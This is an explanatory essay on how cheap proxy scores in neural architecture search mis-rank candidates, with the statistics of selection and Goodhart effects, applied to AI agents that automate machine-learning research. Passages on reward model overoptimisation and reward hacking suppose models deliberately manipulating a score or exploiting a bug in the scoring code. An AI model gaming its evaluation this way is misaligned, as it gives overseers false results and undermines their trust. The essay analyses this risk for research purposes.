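# What the failures of cheap proxies in neural architecture search predict about AI systems that automate machine-learning research

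## Cheap scores in architecture search and in automated research

Neural architecture search (NAS) is the automated design of neural networks. A network's architecture specifies how many layers it has, what operation each layer performs, and which layers feed which. For most of the history of deep learning, engineers designed architectures by trial and error, a process that NAS automates. *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey by White, Safari and colleagues (2022), traces versions of the idea to the late 1980s. NAS drew wide attention only after Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, two researchers at Google Brain, published a large search in 2016.

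An earlier survey, by Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2019), also titled *Neural Architecture Search*, divides any such system into three parts. The search space is the set of architectures the program is able to propose. The search strategy is the rule for choosing what to try next, which can be random sampling, an evolutionary algorithm or reinforcement learning. Performance estimation is whatever puts a number on a candidate. Written as an optimisation problem, the task is

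$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; L_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_{w} L_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the search space, $a$ is an architecture and $w$ is its weights. The inner problem is to train the architecture by finding the weights with the lowest loss on the training data. The outer problem is to choose the architecture whose trained weights do best on held-out validation data. Solving the inner problem once takes a complete training run, so the outer problem requires one run per candidate.

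Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used a small network called the controller to choose, one after another, the filter height, filter width and number of filters for each layer of an architecture. The system trained that architecture for 50 epochs (passes through the data) on 45,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, then measured its accuracy on another 5,000. That accuracy was the controller's reward, so choices that had scored well became more probable in the next round. After 12,800 architectures, Zoph and Le took the best scorer, tuned its learning rate and a few other settings, and trained it to convergence. Their best network had a test error of 3.65%, about the same as the best human designs of the time.

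The search used 800 GPUs at once. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2018) reports that it ran for 28 days, which makes 22,400 GPU-days, or about 1.75 GPU-days for each of the 12,800 candidates. The follow-up search in that paper used 500 faster GPUs for four days. It looked for a small building block on CIFAR-10, then used the best one on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Even 12,800 candidates is a tiny sample, however. DARTS, one of the most popular later search spaces, contains about 10<sup>18</sup> architectures, and no laboratory will ever train more than a tiny fraction of them.

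Zoph and Le wanted to know how accurate each candidate network would be when fully trained, but even their expensive 2016 search ranked candidates by accuracy after 50 epochs. Accuracy after full training is the target, and accuracy after 50 epochs is a proxy, a cheap score that stands in for the target during the search. A full-cost evaluation measures the target directly by training a candidate from scratch on the full schedule.

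Most later work in the field went into making the proxy cheaper still, and three families of proxy matter most here.

- A supernet is one large network that contains every architecture in the search space as a sub-network. Once the supernet has been through training, each candidate gets a score using the weights it inherits, with no training of its own.
- Researchers can also train each candidate for fewer epochs, on less data or at a smaller size. The closeness of such a run to the full one is its fidelity.
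- Zero-cost metrics skip training altogether. They are statistics of an untrained network, usually computed from a single small batch of data.

Cheap scores mostly underestimate accuracy, since a partly trained network performs worse than a fully trained one. Elsken and colleagues point out that this need not matter, because a search only has to rank candidates correctly. A proxy can be wrong about every candidate's accuracy and still be useful if it preserves their order. They also warn, on early evidence, that the order can change dramatically when the proxy evaluation differs too much from the full one.

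### Benchmarks with known answers

Checking whether a proxy preserves the true ranking of architectures requires knowing that ranking, which takes all the training the proxy was supposed to save. The solution is for someone to do that training once and publish the results.

Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) built *NAS-Bench-101*, a tabular benchmark, which is a table of training results for every architecture in a search space. They restricted the space to a cell, a small graph of operations that the full network repeats nine times, with at most seven nodes, nine edges and three kinds of operation. About 423,000 architectures remained after they removed invalid and duplicate graphs. The team trained each one on CIFAR-10 three times at each of four budgets (4, 12, 36 and 108 epochs), for a total of more than five million trained models and over 100 years of computing time on TPUs, Google's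 machine-learning chips. Researchers can use the table to check in milliseconds how well the results after four epochs predict those after 108. They can also calculate a search's regret, which is the gap between the accuracy of the architecture it picked and the best mean test accuracy in the table, 94.32%.

*NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) covers fewer architectures than NAS-Bench-101 but contains more data on each. Its cell has four nodes joined by six edges, and each edge carries one of five operations, which gives 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 architectures. Only 6,466 of these are distinct, because different cells can represent the same network. Dong and Yang trained each architecture for 200 epochs on each of three image datasets and recorded loss and accuracy after every epoch. Because the space has no cap on the number of edges, supernet methods can run on it directly, which they cannot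 do on NAS-Bench-101.

Tables of this kind stay small because every architecture in them has to be trained. In *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks*, Zela, Siems and colleagues (2020) avoided this limit with a benchmark usually known as NAS-Bench-301. They trained about 60,000 architectures from the DARTS space and fitted regression models to predict the accuracy of the rest. On held-out architectures, the best model explained 89% of the variance in accuracy.

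A model fitted to measured accuracies can estimate an architecture's average accuracy better than a single training run does. Training is partly random, so a table entry from a single run is noisy, and a model fitted across thousands of similar architectures smooths out some of that noise. Zela and colleagues tested this on the NAS-Bench-101 data by using one run per architecture to estimate the average of the other two. The raw table entry was off by 0.45 percentage points on average, and the fitted model was off by 0.34.

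The benchmarks have limits that affect any lesson drawn from them. The "true" accuracy in the two tables is measured on small images after a fixed schedule, with the same training settings for every architecture, so it is also a proxy for anyone who cares about larger images or longer training. Zela and colleagues caution that results from spaces this small may not generalise to realistic ones. In their own larger benchmark, a regression model estimates the reference accuracy, so any error measured there comes partly from that model. Even so, it is unusual for a field to have both the cheap score and the accuracy it is meant to predict for hundreds of thousands of candidates.

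### Two measures of agreement

NAS papers usually report the quality of a proxy as a rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings agree on a scale from -1 to 1. A value of 1 means the orderings are identical, -1 means one is the exact reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated. Two versions are common.

Spearman's rho looks at how far each item moves. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$, and there are $n$ items without ties, then

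$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Kendall's tau looks at pairs. A pair of architectures is concordant if proxy and target agree on which of the two is better, and discordant if they disagree. With $N_c$ concordant and $N_d$ discordant pairs,

$$\tau = \frac{N_c - N_d}{\tfrac{1}{2}n(n-1)}$$

Take five architectures with invented numbers, where the proxy is accuracy after a short run and the target is accuracy after full training.

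| Architecture | Target (%) | Target rank | Proxy (%) | Proxy rank | $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94.1 | 1 | 71 | 3 | -2 | 4 |
| B | 93.8 | 2 | 78 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 93.2 | 3 | 74 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 92.5 | 4 | 60 | 5 | -1 | 1 |
| E | 91.0 | 5 | 65 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so $\rho = 1 - (6 \times 8)/(5 \times 24) = 1 - 48/120 = 0.6$.

The proxy wrongly ranks A below B, A below C, and E above D. It orders the other seven of the ten pairs (AD, AE, BC, BD, BE, CD, CE) correctly, so $\tau = (7 - 3)/10 = 0.4$.

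The same data give 0.6 on one measure and 0.4 on the other, which is a good reason never to compare one paper's rho with another paper's tau. Tau has the plainer meaning of the two. Without ties, every pair is either concordant or discordant, so $N_c + N_d = N$, where $N = \tfrac{1}{2}n(n-1)$ is the total number of pairs. Substituting $N_d = N - N_c$ into the formula gives $\tau = (2N_c - N)/N$, and therefore

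$$\frac{N_c}{N} = \frac{1 + \tau}{2}$$

The share of correctly ordered pairs in the example is (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7, which matches the count of seven in ten. Random guessing would order five in ten correctly on average.

*How Powerful are Performance Predictors in Neural Architecture Search?* (White, Zela and colleagues, 2021) compared 31 cheap scoring methods. With a budget of about twelve GPU-days for preparation and ten seconds per architecture, the best method reached a tau of 0.73 on NAS-Bench-201, which means it ranked about 86 pairs in 100 correctly. *SGAS* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2019) reports ten runs of one version of a popular supernet method, with a tau of -0.29 between the ten resulting architectures' scores during the search and their final accuracies. The search therefore ranked about 16 of the 45 possible pairs correctly, compared with the 22 or 23 expected by chance, though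 ten runs is a small sample.

Both measures give the bottom of the list as much weight as the top, but a search uses only the top. In the five-item example, the proxy ranks B first, though B is actually second, 0.3 percentage points worse than the best. The tau of 0.4 does not determine the size of that loss, because swapping a few numbers could give the same tau while the proxy picks the best architecture or a much worse one.

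### The loop of a research agent

A research agent is an AI system that proposes, runs and judges machine-learning experiments in a loop. The agent, usually a large language model with access to a computer, reads the current training code and the results so far, makes one change to the code, and starts a short training run. When the run ends, the agent checks a single score. It keeps the change if the score has improved and restores the old code otherwise.

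The best-known version is *autoresearch* (2026), a small public project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Each run trains a small language model for five minutes on one GPU, which allows about twelve experiments an hour and a hundred overnight. Runs are scored by validation bits per byte, a measure of how well the model predicts text it has not trained on, where lower is better. Others have reused the recipe almost unchanged. For example, the agent in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) follows the same steps with the same five-minute limit.

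*Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) describes the procedure as hill climbing guided by a language model, and it has the same three parts as an architecture search. The search space is every program the agent could write into the file it may edit. The search strategy is the language model, which *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) formalises as a policy $\pi(c_t \mid H_{t-1})$, a rule that takes the history of results $H_{t-1}$ and returns the next experiment $c_t$. Performance estimation is the five-minute run. Karpathy says that this run selects for the best model for a given machine within that time budget. For somebody who wants a model that is good after weeks of training on thousands of chips, the five-minute score is a low-fidelity proxy of the kind architecture search has used for years.

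Some of the people who built the NAS benchmarks have already treated the agent's task as an ordinary search problem. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) extracted 14 adjustable settings from the training script in Karpathy's setup and gave nine methods 24 hours of GPU time each, with three repeats. The starting score was about 0.991, and lower is better. A standard optimiser from 2011, which contains no language model, reached 0.9768 on average. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, free to rewrite the code, reached 0.9770, and random search reached 0.9873. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid of a classical optimiser and the same language model. Newer models may well beat all of these, but optimisers and agents would still be interchangeable in the loop, because they all optimise the same five-minute score.

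Karpathy rejects the comparison with NAS. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when critics told him he had rediscovered an old technique, he called earlier architecture search "totally useless by comparison". His agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can look things up on the internet. He is right that this is a far stronger search strategy in a far larger search space, but it does not change how candidates are scored. Karpathy recommends the loop for any metric that is efficient to evaluate or has a more efficient proxy, such as training a smaller network. He also expects the leading laboratories to have agents tune small models and then promote the most promising ideas to larger scales. This works only if the ranking of ideas in small runs largely holds in large ones.

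A capable agent might do better on this point than the old algorithms, since it may know which kinds of change tend to hold up at scale. It might also do worse, because it is so good at finding whatever improves the score. We can't settle this by looking up the true results, because nobody can list all the programs an agent might write, let alone fully train them. Researchers have been able to measure the errors of proxy scores on a large scale in architecture search, but it is an open question how well those errors predict what research agents will get wrong.

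## What a rank correlation says about the candidate that wins

To work out from a rank correlation how good the winning candidate is on the target, we also need to assume a shape for the distribution of scores. The simplest assumption is that proxy and target scores are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and the relationship between them is a straight line plus normal scatter.

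Let $T$ be a candidate's target value and $S$ its proxy score, each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the search space. Let $r$ be the ordinary linear correlation between them. Every target value then splits into two parts:

$$T = rS + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a standard normal variable that is independent of $S$. The search draws $n$ candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest $S$. Since it looks only at $S$, the choice has no effect on $\varepsilon$, which still averages zero for the winner. That leaves

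$$\mathbb{E}[T_{\text{winner}}] = r\,m_n, \qquad m_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\varphi(x)\,dx$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, and $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. The integral has no simple closed form for large $n$, but a computer evaluates it in a moment, as *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) demonstrates. The table shows the result in standard deviations of the target.

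| Candidates ($n$) | Perfect evaluation ($m_n$) | Winner at $r = 0.7$ | Winner at $r = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.57 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.40 | 1.46 |

With 1,000 candidates and $r = 0.7$, the winner is 2.27 standard deviations above average, about as good as the best of 53 random candidates evaluated in full. With $r = 0.3$, the winner is only as good as the best of three or four, and scoring a million candidates raises that only to the best of eight or nine. Suppose each proxy score takes a hundredth of the compute of a full evaluation, so that 1,000 scores take as much as ten full evaluations. The first proxy then finds a much better architecture than fully training ten random ones would, while the second finds a worse one.

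For jointly normal scores, Kendall's tau converts to a linear correlation by $r = \sin(\pi\tau/2)$, so $r = 0.7$ corresponds to a tau of 0.49 and $r = 0.3$ to a tau of 0.19. White and colleagues measured a tau of 0.73 for their best predictor, which corresponds to $r \approx 0.91$. At that correlation, 1,000 scores would be as useful as nearly 400 full evaluations. These figures are only a rough guide because real accuracies have a ceiling and a long tail of failures.

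### The optimizer's curse

The winner's proxy score is also too high on average. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for business decisions. Its simplest example has three options, each truly worth zero, and an unbiased estimate of each with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85 instead of zero, because picking the highest estimate favours large positive errors.

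We can calculate the size of this effect in a search by writing the proxy on the target's scale as $P = T + Z$, where $Z$ is an independent error with mean zero. If $T$ has a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation is $r$, then $P$ has a standard deviation of $1/r$. The winner's proxy score averages $m_n/r$, while its target value averages $r\,m_n$. Its real advantage over an average candidate is therefore $r^2$ times its apparent advantage, or 49% of it at $r = 0.7$ and 9% at $r = 0.3$.

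Suppose the architectures in a search space have a mean accuracy of 92%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. If the correlation between proxy score and true accuracy is $r = 0.7$, the candidate that scores highest out of 1,000 will, on average, appear to reach 94.3% but actually reach 93.1%. The candidate with the highest true accuracy would average 93.6%.

The same shrinkage applies to any particular score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that for normal variables with zero mean

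$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid P = p] = p\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)} = r^2 p$$

so a researcher who knows $r$ can correct the winner's score by multiplying its lead over the average by $r^2$. This makes the reported result honest. It does not find a better architecture, because if every score is equally noisy, the correction shrinks all the leads by the same factor and leaves the order alone. If some candidates have noisier scores than others, theirs shrink more, and the winner can change.

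Smith and Winkler's remedy is a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates how much the options really differ and uses that estimate to set how far each score is pulled towards the group average. A parallel paper published a year later arrived at the same method, as a co-author recalls in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). The disappointment is smaller when the options are far apart in true value. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results, but this pattern still held. The curse is worst late in a search, when the remaining candidates are all about equally good.

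### Agreement among the best candidates

A proxy with a good overall correlation can be nearly useless for telling the best candidates apart. Consider only the architectures in the true top 10%. Their target values are close together, with a standard deviation $s$ of 0.41 where the whole space has 1. The proxy's scatter is as large as before. The correlation inside the group is

$$r_{\text{top}} = \frac{r\,s}{\sqrt{r^2 s^2 + 1 - r^2}}$$

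For $r = 0.7$ this gives 0.37. In the top 5% the correlation is 0.34, and in the top 1% it is 0.29.

*Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of zero-cost metrics, reports sharp falls of this kind for most metrics within the top 5% of NAS-Bench-201 and concludes that searches will tend to miss the best networks. That is true, but part of the fall is arithmetic and would occur even with a perfectly well-behaved proxy. The formula $r\,m_n$ already accounts for that part. The warning sign is a proxy that does worse at the top than a normal model with the same correlation predicts.

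Some proxies are worse at identifying the best architectures than their overall rank correlation suggests. In *Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures*, Ning, Tang and colleagues (2020) used a trained supernet to score architectures from the DARTS space. Ranking by the supernet's accuracy gave a tau of 0.38, and 13.8% of the architectures in the proxy's top 5% were in the true top 5%. A normal model with that tau would predict about 28%. Ranking by the supernet's loss gave a tau of 0.51 and an overlap of 31%, where the normal model predicts about 41%.

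*Training-free Neural Architecture Search through Variance of Knowledge of Deep Network Weights* (Týbl and Neumann, 2025) gives a small example of how rank correlations can favour the wrong proxy. Ten networks have accuracies of 100, 90 and so on down to 10. One ranking is perfect except that the best two networks have swapped places with the third and fourth, which gives a tau of 0.82 and a rho of 0.90. A second ranking gets the top six right and reverses the worst four, which gives a tau of 0.73 and a rho of 0.88. Both measures score the first ranking higher, even though it puts the third-best network first and a search using the second ranking would find the best one.

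Several groups have therefore turned to measures that focus on the top of the list. Ning and colleagues use the overlap described above, known as precision at K, and *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (2022) suggests it may be more useful than Spearman's rho. Týbl and Neumann use a measure, borrowed from search engines, that gives most weight to the first few results. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Good Performance Estimation strategies are All You Need in Neural Architecture Search*, argue against using tau as the standard criterion and propose one more closely tied to a search's final result.

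### Random noise and systematic bias

So far a proxy's error has been a single quantity, but it has two sources that behave very differently. Random noise changes from run to run, because of the random starting weights or the order of the data. Systematic bias is an error that recurs for the same kind of candidate. If short training runs favour small networks, they will favour small networks again tomorrow. For candidate $i$ in run $j$,

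$$P_{ij} = T_i + B_i + N_{ij}$$

where $B_i$ is the bias and $N_{ij}$ the noise. Averaging $k$ runs divides the variance of the noise by $k$ and leaves the bias untouched. If the bias is unrelated to the target, the correlation after $k$ runs is

$$r_k = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_B^2 + \sigma_N^2/k}}$$

where each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. The table compares three proxies that all have $r = 0.7$ after one run. Each cell gives the correlation, then the expected target value of the best of 1,000 candidates.

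| Runs per candidate | Error all noise | Half noise, half bias (by variance) | Error all bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70, 2.27 | 0.70, 2.27 | 0.70, 2.27 |
| 4 | 0.89, 2.89 | 0.78, 2.52 | 0.70, 2.27 |
| 16 | 0.97, 3.14 | 0.80, 2.60 | 0.70, 2.27 |
| Unlimited | 1.00, 3.24 | 0.81, 2.63 | 0.70, 2.27 |

A single measured correlation is not enough to tell these three proxies apart. Repeating the measurement can separate out the noise, but detecting a bias requires comparing the proxy with the target.

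Many cells in NAS-Bench-201 are different descriptions of the same network, and Ning and colleagues found that this biased the scores. They trained three supernets and averaged their scores, which should remove much of the noise, but the average still ranked a very simple network, a single convolution, near the top. The space contained 31 equivalent descriptions of that network, so training sampled it far more often than its rivals and tuned the shared weights to suit it. More averaging would not have corrected this bias. When they sampled each distinct network equally often, the overlap between the top-ranked networks and the true top 5% rose from 21.3% to 46.7%.

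Agreement between different proxies can mislead in the same way. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* used each of five gradient-based metrics to pick a network from NAS-Bench-201 for CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. All five picks had an accuracy of 60.02%, though the best network in the benchmark reaches 73.51% and picking the one with the most parameters gives 71.11%. Ning and colleagues had already traced the fault in three of these metrics, which add up the sizes of gradients. Gradients explode in networks without skip connections (links that carry a layer's input past it), so bad networks get enormous scores.

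### When more selection stops helping

Selection pressure is how hard a search optimises its score, and its simplest measure is the number of candidates $n$. In the normal model, more selection always helps, but with diminishing returns, because $m_n$ grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. More selection can do harm only if one of the model's assumptions is false.

The general case needs no bell curves. Let $u$ be a candidate's percentile on the proxy, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and let $g(u)$ be the average target value of candidates at that percentile. The best of $n$ independent draws has a percentile with density $n u^{n-1}$, so its expected target value is

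$$f(n) = \int_0^1 g(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du$$

Integrating by parts and differentiating, with $n$ treated as continuous, gives

$$f'(n) = \int_0^1 g'(u)\,u^n(-\ln u)\,du$$

Searching more candidates helps when this integral is positive, makes no difference when it is zero and hurts when it is negative. The weight $u^n(-\ln u)$ peaks at $u = e^{-1/n}$, which is close to $1 - 1/n$. For a search over 1,000 candidates, the sign therefore depends mostly on whether the target still rises with the proxy around the top 0.1% of scores. An overall rank correlation contains almost no information about that region.

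Gao and colleagues measured what happens there in the training of language models. A reward model is a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers use its score as a proxy for human judgement. Because human labels are expensive, the team used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. A language model then wrote $n$ answers to each question, and the small reward model picked the one it scored highest. The large model's score for that answer was the target.

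The average target score first rose with $n$ and then fell. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge". The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score (0.90 against 0.23) and a lower target score (-0.34 against 0.48). Single questions are noisy, but averages over many questions followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

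Here $R$ is the gain in the target, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted for each reward model. The quantity under the square root is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the chosen answers from the model's usual ones. The gain peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta$, where the derivative $\alpha - 2\beta d$ is zero and so $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is a gain of 1.25 at about 1,400 answers. At 60,000 answers, about 40 times as many, the gain is 1.16, only 7% lower.

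The two terms have different causes. In the normal model the gain is roughly proportional to $d$, so $\alpha$ reflects the ordinary loss from noise. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mostly to features that stop being useful at the extremes. If longer answers were usually better in the reward model's training data, the model learns to reward length, and strong selection then produces answers that are far too long. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. The team chose the formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then found that it held up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a fit after the fact. They warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could deliberately manipulate the score, which they did not think the models of 2022 could do.

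Later work has found the same rise and fall elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, $d(\alpha - \beta\ln d)$, to results from methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the target, accuracy on school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as the number of sampled answers grew. Subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar answers removed the fall.

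If $g$ changes direction at most once, the winner's expected value also changes direction at most once as $n$ grows, so anyone who has seen it peak can stop there. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states this result for every bounded target, which is too broad. For example, $g(u) = u - u^{10} + u^{100}$ rises, dips and rises again. The winner's expected value is then 0.42 at $n = 1$, 0.55 at $n = 4$, 0.45 at $n = 25$ and 0.92 at $n = 1{,}000$, so it changes direction twice.

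Selecting from more candidates can also stop helping without doing harm, because the proxy contains limited information. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models a proxy learned from $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers and shows that the best achievable gain grows as $\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence. Since $K$ is about $\ln n$ for $n$ candidates, the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted the peak gain very well. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fitted almost equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. A predictor of architecture accuracy trained on a few hundred fully trained networks presumably has a similar limit.

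Rare but enormous errors are the most dangerous case. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a score $P = T + Z$ in which the error $Z$ is independent of the target. If very large errors are rare enough (a light tail) and the target has no upper limit, candidates with higher and higher scores have higher and higher target values, without bound. If $Z$ has a heavy tail, so that extreme errors become rare more slowly than any exponential, and $T$ has a sufficiently lighter one, then

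$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[T \mid P \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[T]$$

The candidates with the most extreme scores are then no better than average, because a huge score is more likely to come from a huge error than from a huge target value.

A proxy can correlate almost perfectly with the target and still pick a poor winner, as an invented example shows. Suppose a proxy is perfect, except that one candidate in 10,000 has a fault that adds ten standard deviations to its score. Its linear correlation with the target is 0.995 and Kendall's tau is 0.9998. Among 1,000 candidates, the one with the highest proxy score averages 2.94 standard deviations above the mean on the target, close to the 3.24 averaged by the candidate that is actually best. Among 10,000, the top scorer averages only 1.59, because the pool now usually contains a faulty candidate, which wins. A proxy with normally distributed noise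 and $r = 0.7$ would average 2.70 on the same pool.

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found that their scores were mostly light-tailed, though they doubt that real errors are independent of the target. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, which limits how wrong an accuracy-based proxy can be about a single network. Sums of gradients have no such limit, and a research agent's score has none either if some program in its search space can exploit a bug in the scoring code.

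### Silent divergence

In Gao and colleagues' experiment the fall was visible because the team had the target score for every answer. A real search usually has only its proxy and perhaps a few checks, such as a repeat run or a second dataset. Let $\bar S_n$, $\bar T_n$ and $\bar C_{j,n}$ be the winner's average proxy score, target value and result on check $j$ when the search has tried $n$ candidates. Silent divergence occurs between $n$ and some larger number $n'$ when

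$$\bar S_{n'} > \bar S_n, \qquad \bar T_{n'} \le \bar T_n, \qquad \bar C_{j,n'} \ge \bar C_{j,n} \ \text{ for every check } j$$

The proxy inequality holds almost automatically, since the best of a larger pool has a higher score. The target inequality holds when the score rewards a feature that has stopped helping the target. The last condition requires that no check penalises that feature. The same conditions apply to an agent that keeps each change that improves its score, with the number of experiments replacing the number of candidates.

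Ning and colleagues' supernet for the DARTS space had a bias that meets the first two conditions. They compared 2,336 pairs of architectures that were identical except that one had a skip connection where the other had a particular large convolution. Switching to the convolution raised the supernet's score in 94.9% of pairs but raised true accuracy in only 39.0%. Among the largest architectures, the figures were 92.3% and 15.3%. A search that followed the score would keep adding these convolutions, and each addition to a large network would usually make it worse.

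Whether anyone notices a biased score depends on how the winning change is checked. Suppose a research agent's five-minute score favours changes that speed up early learning but don't improve the result of a long run. A much longer run would expose this bias. Repeating the five-minute run with a new random seed would show whether the win was luck, but the repeat has the same bias. Testing on fresh text would expose a model that had adapted to the old validation text, but not one that only learns faster early on.

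Pure noise is easier to catch. When a search has run out of real improvements, the best score keeps rising because each new experiment is another chance to get lucky. If the loop never repeats a run, this stall also goes unnoticed, but one fresh run of the winner is usually enough to show that most of the gain was luck.

A noisy check that takes little compute can still be useful, provided that its average result falls when the target falls. But ten accurate checks would miss the problem if they all rewarded the same useless feature.

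## Weight-sharing supernets

Ning and colleagues' supernet gave higher scores to convolutions that made most networks worse. The reason lies in how a supernet produces a score.

### How a supernet scores a candidate

*Fitting the Search Space of Weight-sharing NAS with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2020) uses a search space of 19-layer networks in which each layer is one of six variants of the same block. That makes 6<sup>19</sup>, or about 6 × 10<sup>14</sup>, possible networks. The supernet holds all six blocks at every layer, so it needs only 19 × 6 = 114 sets of weights. Choosing one block per layer gives a path through the supernet, and each path is a candidate network.

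The usual training procedure picks one path at random for each batch of data, runs the batch through it and updates only the weights on that path. If $W$ is the full set of shared weights and $W_a$ is the part that architecture $a$ uses, the whole method is

$$W^* = \arg\min_{W} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{Uniform}(\mathcal{A})}\big[L_{\text{train}}(W_a, a)\big], \qquad \hat a = \arg\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} L_{\text{val}}(W^*_a, a)$$

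An exact search would find the best weights $w^*(a)$ for each architecture separately. The supernet's shared weights $W^*$ are a compromise that minimises the average loss over all architectures. As Dhanush M and Joseph (2026) describe in *Low-Rank Weight Sharing for Neural Architecture Search*, a convolution may receive its input from one layer in some architectures and from a different layer in others, so an update that suits one input can make the filter worse for the other.

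Most candidate architectures in a supernet are never trained as complete networks. Pourchot, Ducarouge and Sigaud (2020), in *To Share or Not To Share*, trained supernets on NAS-Bench-101 for 432 epochs of 157 batches. That is 67,824 batches, enough to sample at most 16% of the 423,000 architectures. The rest are scored using weights that were trained as parts of other architectures.

The inherited weights also need a correction before scoring. Most image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs by their mean and standard deviation. During training these statistics come from the current batch, and the network stores a running average for later use. In a supernet each batch goes through a different architecture, so the stored mean becomes

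$$\hat\mu = \sum_i \alpha_i \mu_i$$

where $\mu_i$ is the mean under architecture $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its share of the average. This blend may fit no individual candidate. Yu, Ranftl and Salzmann (2021), in *An Analysis of Super-Net Heuristics in Weight-Sharing NAS*, found that it left many architectures with an accuracy of about 10% on CIFAR-10, which is what guessing among ten classes would achieve. The remedy is to run a few batches through the candidate and recompute the statistics. Pourchot and colleagues did this with four batches, and the Spearman correlation between supernet scores and true accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.56.

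The candidate then classifies the validation images, and its accuracy is its score. This took 4.48 seconds per candidate on Chen and colleagues' supernet. Researchers then take the top scorer or a shortlist, discard the shared weights and train from scratch, usually at a larger size. Dhanush M and Joseph scored networks of 11 cells, then trained the five best separately for 50 epochs. The supernet's top scorer came third. They built their final classifier from 26 much wider cells.

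Scores from different stages of a search are not comparable either. In Dhanush M and Joseph's search, the best score never exceeded 28.4% in the first three rounds, then jumped to 41.3% in the fourth and last. The shared weights had trained for longer by then, so the jump does not show that the search had found better architectures.

### DARTS and its collapse

DARTS, short for differentiable architecture search, does not sample candidates. Every operation on an edge runs at once, and the edge outputs a weighted average of the results:

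$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} \frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o' \in \mathcal{O}} e^{\alpha_{o'}}}\, o(x)$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of operations, and each operation $o$ has an adjustable number $\alpha_o$. Because the average changes smoothly with $\alpha$, gradient descent can learn the architecture along with the weights. It alternates between a step on the weights to reduce the training loss and a step on the $\alpha$ values to reduce the validation loss. Each edge then keeps the operation with the largest $\alpha$.

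Strictly, each step on $\alpha$ should use weights fully trained for the current $\alpha$, which would require a complete training run every time. The first-order version of DARTS treats the current weights as if they were optimal. The second-order version estimates the weights after one more training step.

The search tunes a blend of eight operations on each edge, then changes the network drastically by discarding seven of them and building a deeper network from what is left. *SGAS* reported a tau of -0.29 between search scores and final accuracies for the second-order version and 0.16 for the first-order version, each from ten runs. For two unrelated rankings of ten items, tau has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so both results are compatible with no relationship. The architectures had also each won their own search, which probably makes them harder to rank than random ones.

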